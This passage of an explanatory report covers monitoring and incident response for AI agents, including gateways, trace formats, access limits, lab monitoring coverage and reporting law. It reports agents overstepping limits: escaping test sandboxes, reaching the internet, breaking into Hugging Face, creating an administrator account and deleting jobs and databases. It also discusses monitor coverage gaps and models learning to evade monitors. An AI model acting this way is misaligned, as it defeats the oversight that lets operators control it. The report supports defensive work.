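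Vendors often cite usage figures instead. One product's website claims more than 4,000 teams use it, and another's reports more than 10 billion monitored outputs. These figures show that people use the products but not how many harmful outputs the products catch. Even the formal evaluations focused on technical measures such as accuracy and speed, and rarely measured whether monitoring had helped the staff or the business.

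The review covers machine learning in general, including older systems that predict sales or detect fraud, so not all nine live evaluations are about agents. The researchers found especially little evidence for generative AI, which includes language-model agents. Many of these tools may still work well. Their makers may have unpublished test results, and live evaluations are hard to run when serious failures are rare and nobody knows how many occur.

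Weak evidence that monitoring works gives managers a reason to delay it, apart from any pressure from rivals. In the two-firm example, monitoring prevents all the damage. If managers believed it would prevent only a quarter, they would expect to save £750,000 and would not spend £1 million on it, even if they had no rival.

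## How agents are monitored in practice

Vendors and laboratories tend to describe the parts of a monitoring system separately, which makes it hard to see how they fit together. The example of the retailer's agent can show this. Suppose the retailer built a monitoring system after the overnight incident, and the agent again orders the deletion of every complaint more than 90 days old.

### One deletion, from login to archive

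The agent has its own account, with a login that expires after an hour. The account lets it read orders, refund up to £10 at a time and edit complaints. It can also delete complaints, because its normal work includes removing duplicates. If it lacked that permission, the database would reject a command to delete one.

Giving each agent a separate account also makes the log more useful, because when several agents share a login, the log shows that one of them acted but not which one. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the internal service on which its agents built their message board, and it removed that credential from new workloads in July. Keeping credentials where the agent can't read them also helps. PocketOS's agent found its token in an ordinary file. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models to store the keys outside the test environment.

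The deletion order goes first to a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that holds each order while checking it. The gateway runs simple rules first because they take milliseconds. One rule counts the complaints the order would remove, gets 1,300, and blocks the order because the limit is 20. A second model can decide whether to allow an order when the rules can't settle it. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model reads any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user.

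If a model takes two seconds to check each tool call, checking all 300 calls in a run would add ten minutes, while checking only the ten that change something would add 20 seconds. The retailer must also decide what happens when the checking system fails. It could sensibly let the agent keep reading but hold all deletions until the checks work again.

After blocking the order, the gateway sends an alert, which should contain the order, the number of complaints affected, the agent's instructions and a way to stop the run. Staff can then see that "tidy up the complaints queue" does not reasonably cover destroying 1,300 records.

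The mistaken refunds again pass every check, and staff find them only in the next morning's offline review. The retailer can then add a comparison of refunds with delivery dates to its automated tests, so that a later version of the agent can't repeat the error unnoticed. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers rarely add such tests, because the tools that display traces are separate from the tools that run tests.

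Finally, the system copies the trace to storage that the agent can't alter. If the retailer keeps traces for 30 days and discovers the refund error in its accounts after 90 nights, two-thirds of the evidence will be gone. But keeping traces longer gives thieves more time to steal the customer complaints they contain. Anthropic faces a similar conflict, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report. Anthropic is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Customers who had chosen to have no data kept would lose that option.

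### The record of one tool call

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that programs produce about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for such data, points out that older conventions had spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent. The newer conventions for generative AI add spans for agent calls.

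On the original night, when nothing blocked the deletion, a record that followed OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* would have looked like this:

| Field | Value | When the convention calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Always |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `delete_complaints` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | `Delete complaints that match a filter` | Recommended if available |
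| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_0006` | Recommended if available |
| `error.type` | Absent, because the call succeeded | Only after an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `{"older_than_days": 90}` | Only if the company opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `{"deleted": 1300}` | Only if the company opts in |

A second record covers the whole run. It identifies the agent, its version, the conversation and the model, as specified in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. If an agent starts to misbehave after an update, a reviewer can use the version to compare runs from before and after.

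Under the default settings, a company's trace records that a call to `delete_complaints` succeeded, but not what it deleted. Huo and colleagues rightly argue that safe deployment must rest on the trace because any agent can produce one, but the default trace omits the two fields that a reviewer of this deletion would need most. The standard fields for a tool call also don't include who approved it or whether anyone can undo it, so a company has to add those itself.

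OpenTelemetry leaves out the contents by default because they are often large and sensitive. For live systems where the contents are large or sensitive, it recommends storing them separately and putting only a reference in the record, so that engineers who watch for outages don't need access to customers' messages. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write those references.

Full traces affect employees too. When an agent helps someone at work, its trace shows what that person asked for, when, and how often they had to correct the agent. In Germany, a works council has a legal say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff in this way. Elsewhere, an employer could still limit who opens the traces and promise not to use them in appraisals. Without such a promise, staff have a reason to move their work to agents that the company doesn't monitor.

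Storing agent traces usually costs less than having a model read them. Huo and colleagues report that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would produce roughly 146 gigabytes of text a year, which costs a few dollars a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Having a model read all of it once would cost about $36,500 a year, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. Storage costs more if each record repeats the whole conversation up to that point, because a 50-step run then takes up about 25 times as much space.

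Some products already use the format. According to Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, Claude Code can send data this way and fills in many of the standard fields itself. But the conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry gave them the status "Development" and has since moved them to their own repository, so a company that builds alerts on particular field names may have to revise those alerts.

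### Reversibility, reach and speed

Companies cannot practically check every agent action equally closely. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes the rule Google proposes for its own agents. Google can review transcripts of low-risk actions later if staff can reverse them and repair any damage, but it needs to block especially dangerous actions before they happen. It also plans to strengthen its safeguards as its models become better at doing harm or avoiding detection.

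A company can apply the same idea by asking whether it can undo an action, how many people or systems the action affects, and how far the harm could spread before someone responds. Take an agent that reads files, sends email and changes a customer database:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach | How fast harm can spread | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary project file | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Slowly | Record it and review a sample |
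| Read a file of passwords | Only by replacing them all | Every system they open | In seconds | No access |
| Email one colleague | No, but a correction is easy | One person | Slowly | Record it and review daily |
| Email one customer | No | One customer | Slowly | Automated check before sending |
| Email 50 or more customers | No | Many customers | In seconds | Approval gate |
| Change one database row | Yes, if the old value survives | One customer | Slowly | Record it and review daily |
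| Change more than 100 rows | Yes, with effort | Many customers | In seconds | Copy the rows, then an approval gate |
| Delete a table or a backup | Perhaps not | The whole company | In seconds | No permission |

Suppose an agent takes 5,500 actions a day, including five mass mailings and two large database changes. At three minutes per approval, reviewing every action would take 275 hours a day. Reviewing only the mailings and database changes would take 21 minutes, and a reviewer with seven requests a day is much more likely to read them than one with thousands.

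An agent can get around such a table by accident. It might change a thousand rows one at a time, which does as much damage as changing them all at once, so the limit should apply to the total over an hour or a day. Two actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an email to an outsider needs closer scrutiny if the agent has just read a confidential contract. A gateway can handle this by requiring approval for all outside email after the agent opens a confidential file, though some approvers will find the rule irritating.

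### Limits that need no observer

Some safeguards work even when nobody reads the alerts, and one of the simplest is a cap on the total. If the retailer limits refunds to £100 a night, about what it normally owes, the agent stops after 25 of its 40 refunds. The mistaken ones would then cost £37.50 on average instead of £60. The cap also delays some refunds that customers are owed, so someone has to deal with those in the morning.

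A rate limit slows an agent down without capping the total number of actions it can take, so it does little for a company that isn't watching the agent. At ten records a minute, the agent that deleted 2,000 customer records a second would have needed 50 hours to empty the same table. In the roughly four minutes the engineer took to stop it, the company would have lost about 40 records instead of 30,000. If nobody had stopped it, the table would still have been empty after 50 hours.

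In a staged release, the agent might begin by only proposing actions, then serve 1% of customers, then 10%, then all of them. This reduces harm if each expansion depends on the results of the previous stage, but only postpones it if the expansions follow a fixed schedule. Each stage also has to include enough runs to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs in one run out of 500 has only an 18% chance of appearing in the first 100 runs. According to Shah and Flynn, Google similarly extends agents' permissions step by step as their behaviour proves sound.

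Automatic rollback returns a system to an earlier version when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as a doubling of the error rate. It works without a person, but only if the measurement responds to the fault. The retailer's error rate, for example, stayed at zero while its agent refunded the wrong customers. Rollback also can't recall an email or a payment, and restoring a whole database to yesterday's state erases today's genuine orders along with the damage.

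A company can recover lost data from backups, provided the agent can't delete them. The company should practise restoring them, as Grigorev now does every night. It must also keep them for longer than errors take to discover. If it keeps copies for 30 days and an agent has been corrupting addresses for 90, every copy contains corrupted addresses.

| Measure | Does it reduce harm if nobody is watching? |
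|---|---|
| Narrow access | Yes |
| Cap on total spending or number of actions | Yes |
| Rate limit | No, it only slows the harm |
| Staged release | Only if each expansion depends on a test |
| Automatic rollback | Yes, for faults that change a measurement |
| Restorable backups | Yes, if someone discovers the loss before the good copies expire |

Some engineers conclude that companies should spend money on narrowing agents' access before spending it on more monitoring. An incident at Anthropic supports this view. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start more agents without permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's offline monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, so people learned of the problem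 from the deletion itself. If the agent had been able to delete only its own jobs, the damage would have been small even without monitoring.

Access limits don't show why an agent acted, as the same incident illustrates. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. A company that can't tell a mistake from sabotage doesn't know whether to correct the instructions or stop using the model. Access limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but found a way to get online.

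It makes sense to narrow an agent's access first and then monitor whatever dangerous access remains. This order also suits a company racing a rival, because a spending cap or a smaller set of permissions may take an afternoon to set up and so hardly delays a launch. The usual obstacle is inconvenience, because an agent with narrow access stops whenever a task needs a new permission, and someone has to decide whether to grant it.

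### Sorting ten thousand findings

Even a well-chosen set of monitors will produce more findings than people can read. Boston and colleagues propose a method for sorting them, adapted from safety engineering in industries such as aerospace and car manufacturing. It works in five steps:

1. Monitors score each run on quality (whether the result is correct), suitability (whether the agent did the task in an appropriate way) and efficiency (whether the result justified the time and money).
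2. Some monitors compare documents within a single run and others compare one run with the rest. A structural monitor checks whether the system's parts pass everything on to one another.
3. The statistical monitors flag unusual values. They subtract the average from a value and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much values normally vary. A result beyond 2 counts as unusual, or beyond 3 for processing times.
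4. The system groups the findings by type and gives each a severity: catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible.
5. Fixed rules send catastrophic and critical findings to people. Marginal ones go to automated tracking, with occasional sampling, and the system handles negligible ones by itself.

The retailer could use the third step on its refunds. If the agent refunds an average of 62% of complaints a night, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a night on which it refunds 100% is 4.75 standard deviations above the average and stands out. But if the agent has misread the courier's dates since its first night, 100% is the average and nothing looks unusual.

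In the full method, severity is only one consideration, alongside how likely a fault is to recur and how much of the system it affects. The researchers' test used severity alone. Its 220 runs produced these findings:

| Type of monitor | Severity | Findings | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Marginal | 10,136 | Automated tracking |
| Across runs | Marginal | 74 | Automated tracking |
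| Across runs | Critical | 23 | People |
| Structural | Critical | 220 | People |

The rules cut the number of findings that people had to investigate 43-fold. But 220 of the 243 critical findings came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden files as documents and so set the expected number of documents at 20 per run when there were only ten. Boston and colleagues disclose this and calculate that the reduction would have been 445-fold without those findings. That figure measures how much reading the method saves, but it doesn't show whether people read the right things.

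The tested system treated every document as an invoice, a serious fault that one monitor detected in every run. That monitor produced 10,057 findings, but the rules classed them all as marginal and sent them to automated tracking. Someone who read only the escalated findings would have learned about the hidden files but missed the fault that was spoiling the system's work. A finding's severity depended largely on which monitor produced it. For example, all 23 critical findings across runs came from one monitor that the researchers had set to "critical" in advance.

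The researchers identified the invoice fault by its regularity. The monitor produced about 46 findings per run with hardly any variation, which suggests a defect built into the system rather than an occasional mistake. Ten thousand marginal findings with the same cause amount to one important finding, so a better rule might combine identical findings, attach the count, and show the result to a person.

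The threshold for processing times was also flawed. In a group of ten documents, no value can lie more than 3 standard deviations from the average, so a monitor that compares ten documents and flags only values beyond that limit will never raise an alarm. This may be why the efficiency monitor that relied on this threshold reported nothing in 220 runs. Any company that copies such a rule should first test it on an obviously bad example.

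### What the laboratories run

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described their monitoring in mid-2026. Google's account comes from Shah and Flynn and from Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026). All three mixed working systems with plans, which the table separates:

| Laboratory | In use | Still being built or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 August | Real-time classifier that blocks escape attempts in internal cyber evaluations; a modified version in higher-risk training; offline monitoring of most internal agents | An updated training classifier; controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |
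| OpenAI, August | Chain-of-thought monitors on frontier models' reward-based training and evaluations, and on internal coding agents; round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | Monitors on every workload with tools; a common baseline for watching accounts and networks; automatic shutdown when nobody answers a page |
| Google, June and July | Monitors in internally deployed agents; a prototype offline monitor, tried on a million coding tasks; a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent | Wider and more efficient coverage; methods for models that hide their reasoning |

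Monitoring a model during training carries a risk that ordinary companies don't face. If the model loses its reward whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, training may teach it to evade the monitor rather than stop misbehaving. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to reduce this risk but does not explain how. The company restarted most of its training with the classifier in place and kept some high-risk environments closed until people could review them.

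Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, and have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. During the run, a monitor that knows the permitted scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes beyond that scope.

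One of the practices is for evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a flaw in the sandbox lets the model online. If the model is told it has no access and that is false, it has a reason to doubt that anything it finds online is real, as happened in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

These practices cost much less than an intrusion, although smaller evaluators may struggle to monitor thousands of attempts live. Anthropic resumed outside evaluations with the practices in place, but it has not said how it checks that evaluators follow them.

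OpenAI's baseline is meant to fix uneven monitoring across its research systems. Every research environment would record the same basic facts about logins, network connections and changes to the infrastructure. OpenAI is also installing sensors on individual machines and planting decoys that no legitimate program has reason to touch. A decoy should cause few false alarms, but it detects only an agent that comes across it.

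Shah and Flynn report that most of the events flagged in Google's million tasks came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, not from hostile intent. They name three measures of a monitoring system: recall, time to response, and coverage, which is the share of activity it examines. They publish no figures for any of them. Coverage matters as much as recall because the share of misconduct caught is the product of the two. A monitor with 90% recall that examines a quarter of an agent's activity will catch about 22% of the misconduct.

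Between February and July, Anthropic's monitoring coverage varied widely by type of traffic, according to figures ai.rud.is took from the August report. One monitor read the model's output whenever the model reasoned at length in the most common agent software. A more thorough monitor, which also read the input, examined 25% of high-impact tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage removed false alarms and passed about 50 runs a week to researchers, few enough for them to read carefully.

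According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents all occurred in the traffic with 0.2% monitoring coverage. How bad that is depends on what the monitor samples. If it samples individual exchanges, it has a 98% chance of examining at least one in a run of 2,000, but only a 2% chance of examining a harmful one if ten of them are harmful. Anthropic seems to have set its rates mainly by the kind of software that sent the traffic. If it had sorted by potential harm, a hacking exercise by a model without its usual safeguards would have ranked near the top.

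Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. An outside specialist from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Separately, Anthropic ran outside contractors' work without the filters that block dangerous biological requests for nearly a year, across roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have caught, so nothing appeared to be wrong. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A smaller company could do much the same by having an agent attempt one forbidden but harmless action every day and investigating whenever no alert arrives.

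## How incidents are handled and reported

After a monitor raises an alert, someone has to decide how serious it is, stop the agent, repair the damage and tell the people affected. Security teams already do this for ordinary break-ins, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to it, SP 800-61. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) notes that NIST wrote the current 2025 version for cybersecurity incidents and asks which AI incidents would justify an update.

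The guide is better suited to a hijacked agent than to one that has misunderstood its task. In a NIST presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separate categories for attacks on AI systems and for harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. Under their working definition, an attack must endanger a system "without lawful authority", but the retailer's agent had permission for everything it did. In May 2026 NIST was still planning its guidance on both categories.

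The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, covers incident response from preparation to postmortem. However, all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, and its example of a "rogue" agent is one that closes a curtain when somebody says thanks. Its advice on who should do what, and in what order, is more useful.

### A night of misdirected emails

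Suppose one night the retailer's agent sends 400 customers an apology with another customer's complaint attached, including a name and address. Every email goes out without a technical error, which triggers no alert. At 7 a.m. a customer writes in to object.

Companies often learn of incidents from people rather than from automated monitors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. The retailer's customer service staff therefore need a direct way to reach whoever can stop the agent. Otherwise the warning may sit in the complaints queue, which the agent itself sorts.

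The next step is to rate the incident's severity. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests considering how far the damage extends, which regulators may be involved and how customers are affected. An ordinary software fault usually repeats in the same form, so a few examples show its extent, but an agent may attach the wrong complaint in one run and the wrong invoice in the next, so staff have to search every run. They should also consider what the agent can still access, because OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have looked minor to anyone who considered only the damage so far.

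Stopping an agent is harder than stopping an ordinary program because the agent may have started other agents or scheduled work for later. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that companies tend to shut down everything when they can't tell which part to isolate. It recommends a separate control with higher privileges that keeps working if the agent fails.

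Programmers often have software repeat failed requests automatically. This is sensible when a network drops out, but it also restarts an agent that somebody has deliberately stopped. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build on its models, tells them not to retry a blocked task automatically. Customers also can't rely on OpenAI to stop every agent for them, because it can automatically stop some conversations but only sends alerts about others, and this monitoring doesn't cover one of its older interfaces.

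Staff then revoke the agent's credentials, including any it found or created, because ending a run does not disable accounts the agent has created. On 19 July one of OpenAI's agents created an administrator account for itself. OpenAI began stopping the runs 49 minutes later but did not delete the account until more than seven hours after that.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to copy the evidence before containing an incident. This is reasonable for a slow problem such as poisoned training data, but it would be a mistake with an agent that deletes 2,000 records a second. The retailer can preserve evidence without delaying containment by continuously copying traces elsewhere and by freezing the agent's machine instead of wiping it. The evidence matters more than it would for ordinary software, because a model may behave differently when staff rerun it with the same input. They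 need the original outputs, the instructions, the model version and what each tool returned.

Asking an agent to repair its own mistake can fail, as the software engineer Vanlightly explains in *Remediation*. A user asked Google's Gemini agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and lost the files by moving them to a place that did not exist. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. An agent with a false picture of the system will also use that picture to plan its repair, so Vanlightly recommends recovery tools that don't depend on the agent's picture of the system.

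The retailer can't unsend the emails, but it can ask the recipients to delete them and check whether any of the exposed addresses belong to people at particular risk. Under EU and British data protection law, a company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers. These duties apply whether an agent, an employee or an intruder caused the breach. The person who briefs the regulator should have the trace at hand, because an incomplete first account can do the company more harm than the incident itself, as Cruise found.

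### Who may order a stop

In the Coalition for Secure AI's example division of work, the incident commander alone is accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer carries out the order, lawyers advise, and the communications staff learn of the decision. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, adds that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. Understanding why an AI system failed can take weeks, and somebody has to decide what happens to the system in the meantime.

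Companies should decide who has the authority to stop an agent before an incident happens, because the incentives during one favor waiting. An engineer who stops a profitable agent over a false alarm will have to explain the decision to an angry manager. If the engineer waits and the alarm is real, the blame will probably fall on several people, or on the agent. The manager who owns the product has even more reason to wait.

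A sensible rule would let anyone on call stop an agent but require a named senior person outside the product team to approve the restart. That senior person, rather than the person on call, should weigh the lost business. If engineers must consult a lawyer before stopping an agent, containment is delayed until the lawyer responds, though the lawyer could advise just as well afterward.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rules

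OpenAI rewrote its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and published more detail about them than most companies do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a sequence with two separate half-hours:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates each token, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the agent's tool actions and whatever reasoning is available.
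2. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system's bringing the activity to light.
3. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. Those teams may end the experiment immediately. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

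An agent could therefore keep running for an hour after the system first flags it, even if everyone meets the targets. It could run longer if the monitors are slow to detect a problem or the pause takes time to carry out. An hour is short compared with the eight days the break-in went unnoticed, but OpenAI still needs real-time blocking to prevent damage that takes only seconds.

The last step introduces a new rule that a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. On 27 June, uncertainty had favoured continuing the experiment.

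The alert of 27 June was accurate, but responders dismissed it as normal for a hacking test. They could do so again if OpenAI counts such alerts as false positives. It would be better to judge an alert by whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope.

Whether the rule is affordable depends on how often the monitor's alerts are genuine. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and lost work, and an unstopped escape costs $5 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 0.4%. Pausing for every alert would easily be justified if one in twelve were genuine, but not if only one in a thousand were.

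OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company requires it for all reward-based training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August, the company has also required monitoring whenever an Astra model uses tools.

When OpenAI described the new process in August, it had set a deadline for stopping an experiment but was still working out which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. The quick restart of 7 July suggests that the rules for restarting matter as much as the deadline for stopping.

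### Postmortems without blame

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. The review should produce a timeline, an analysis of causes, and a list of changes, each with an owner and a deadline. It should also be blameless, because people who expect punishment tend to leave things out. In a blameless review, the reviewers assume people acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why a mistaken decision seemed right at the time.

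A good postmortem of the misdirected emails would explain why the email tool let the agent attach one customer's complaint to a message for another. Fixing the tool protects the company from the same error when another employee or model uses it. If investigators conclude only that the employee who set up the agent was careless, or that the model made a mistake, they stop before they have found something to fix.

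A blameless postmortem still has to record who made each decision and why. The public version can leave out the names, but it should keep the reasons. OpenAI's account of 27 June does not include them.

Lawyers have good reason to worry about such documents, since a frank list of a company's errors is very useful to someone suing it. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, but that protection often doesn't extend to a report on what went wrong. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often ran the response so as to keep its findings confidential, and sometimes told investigators not to write a final report. This reduces the company's legal risk but leaves its engineers with less information to learn from.

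American law partly addresses this problem in aviation by barring the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still obtain and use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI postmortems would give companies one less reason to avoid written records. They would still have commercial reasons for secrecy, because a detailed postmortem can reveal what an unreleased model can do or where a company's defences are weak. A laboratory could write a full version for its own staff and a shorter one for the public, and let an outside reviewer check that the shorter one leaves out nothing important.

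### Legal duties in December 2026

Laws written specifically for AI apply mainly to the companies that develop the most capable models. They require little of a business that connects an agent to its own database.

| Rule | Status | Who must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
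| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Set largely by member states |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
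| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's postponement matters most to ordinary companies. The Act will require companies to monitor any high-risk system they use, such as one that sorts job applicants or assesses people's credit, and to keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment agreed in 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for most such uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even then, an agent that answers complaints or writes code will usually not count as high-risk.

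A voluntary EU code of practice gives providers of general-purpose models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The American federal government relies on voluntary commitments. President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company's monitors work, a check that none of the state reporting duties requires. But the accord imposes no fines, and the audits have not begun.

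### Incidents that nobody had to report

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report what its agents did. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth has three conditions: the model must deceive its developer to evade controls, it must do so outside a test designed to provoke this, and the episode must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents arguably met the first two conditions,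 but it is doubtful that they met the third. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company would have to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether it must be reported, although reports are meant to prompt investigation. A required report has to include little more than the date and a short summary.

Definitions elsewhere differ widely. Sidhu and colleagues compare several of them and find that some include events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition and the EU's require harm that has happened. Applied to three events, the definitions give roughly these answers:

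| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway blocks the retailer's agent from deleting 1,300 complaints | Arguably, as a near harm | No | No | No |
| PocketOS's agent deletes its live database | Yes | Probably, as harm to property | Only if the harm to property is serious | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably | Arguable | No, according to the state |

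These differences make incident counts hard to compare and leave regulators with almost no information about near misses, which are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other hazardous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. There is also no agreement on whether to count one incident or 50 when a faulty model makes the same mistake at 50 companies.

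California has a second reporting channel that could provide more information, depending on how thoroughly companies assess their own risks. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center accepts these summaries confidentially.

California has not yet shown how strictly it will enforce SB 53. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

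### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The EU could become the first authority to penalise a laboratory for what its agents did during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was looking into the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The Commission's AI Office had asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

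*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so as of 6 December it had not opened a formal case against either.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

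Whether the exemption applies is debatable. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real platform. But that exclusion seems to be meant for planned trials, and neither company planned for its agents to leave the sandbox. The exemption is also easier to claim for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, than for a model already on sale.

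If the exemption applies, the Act does little to regulate some of the riskiest uses of AI, in which a laboratory runs its strongest models with their safeguards switched off. If it doesn't apply, laboratories may have to defend failed experiments to a regulator, and might run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. A narrower reading would avoid both problems by exempting an experiment until it affects someone outside the laboratory.

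### Whether reporting duties offset competition

In the two-firm example, both firms monitored once each expected to pay more than £5 million for the damage its own agent did. A reporting duty can raise a firm's expected loss if customers leave or regulators act after a report. SB 53 raises it only slightly, because its maximum fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a large training run and applies to failing to report an incident, not failing to prevent one. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is a much stronger deterrent, since it would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

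Reports could also help companies check whether their rivals are keeping a promise to monitor. But the California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests, partly to protect trade secrets and security. Rivals and customers will therefore learn little from them, although the state must publish an anonymized annual summary from 2027.

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that mandatory disclosure has a modest benefit. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they required companies to tell customers about stolen data. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The study can't separate the effect of better security from that of customers protecting themselves once they knew. Some companies also responded by hiding breaches. Uber's security chief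 concealed the theft of data on 57 million people in 2016, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

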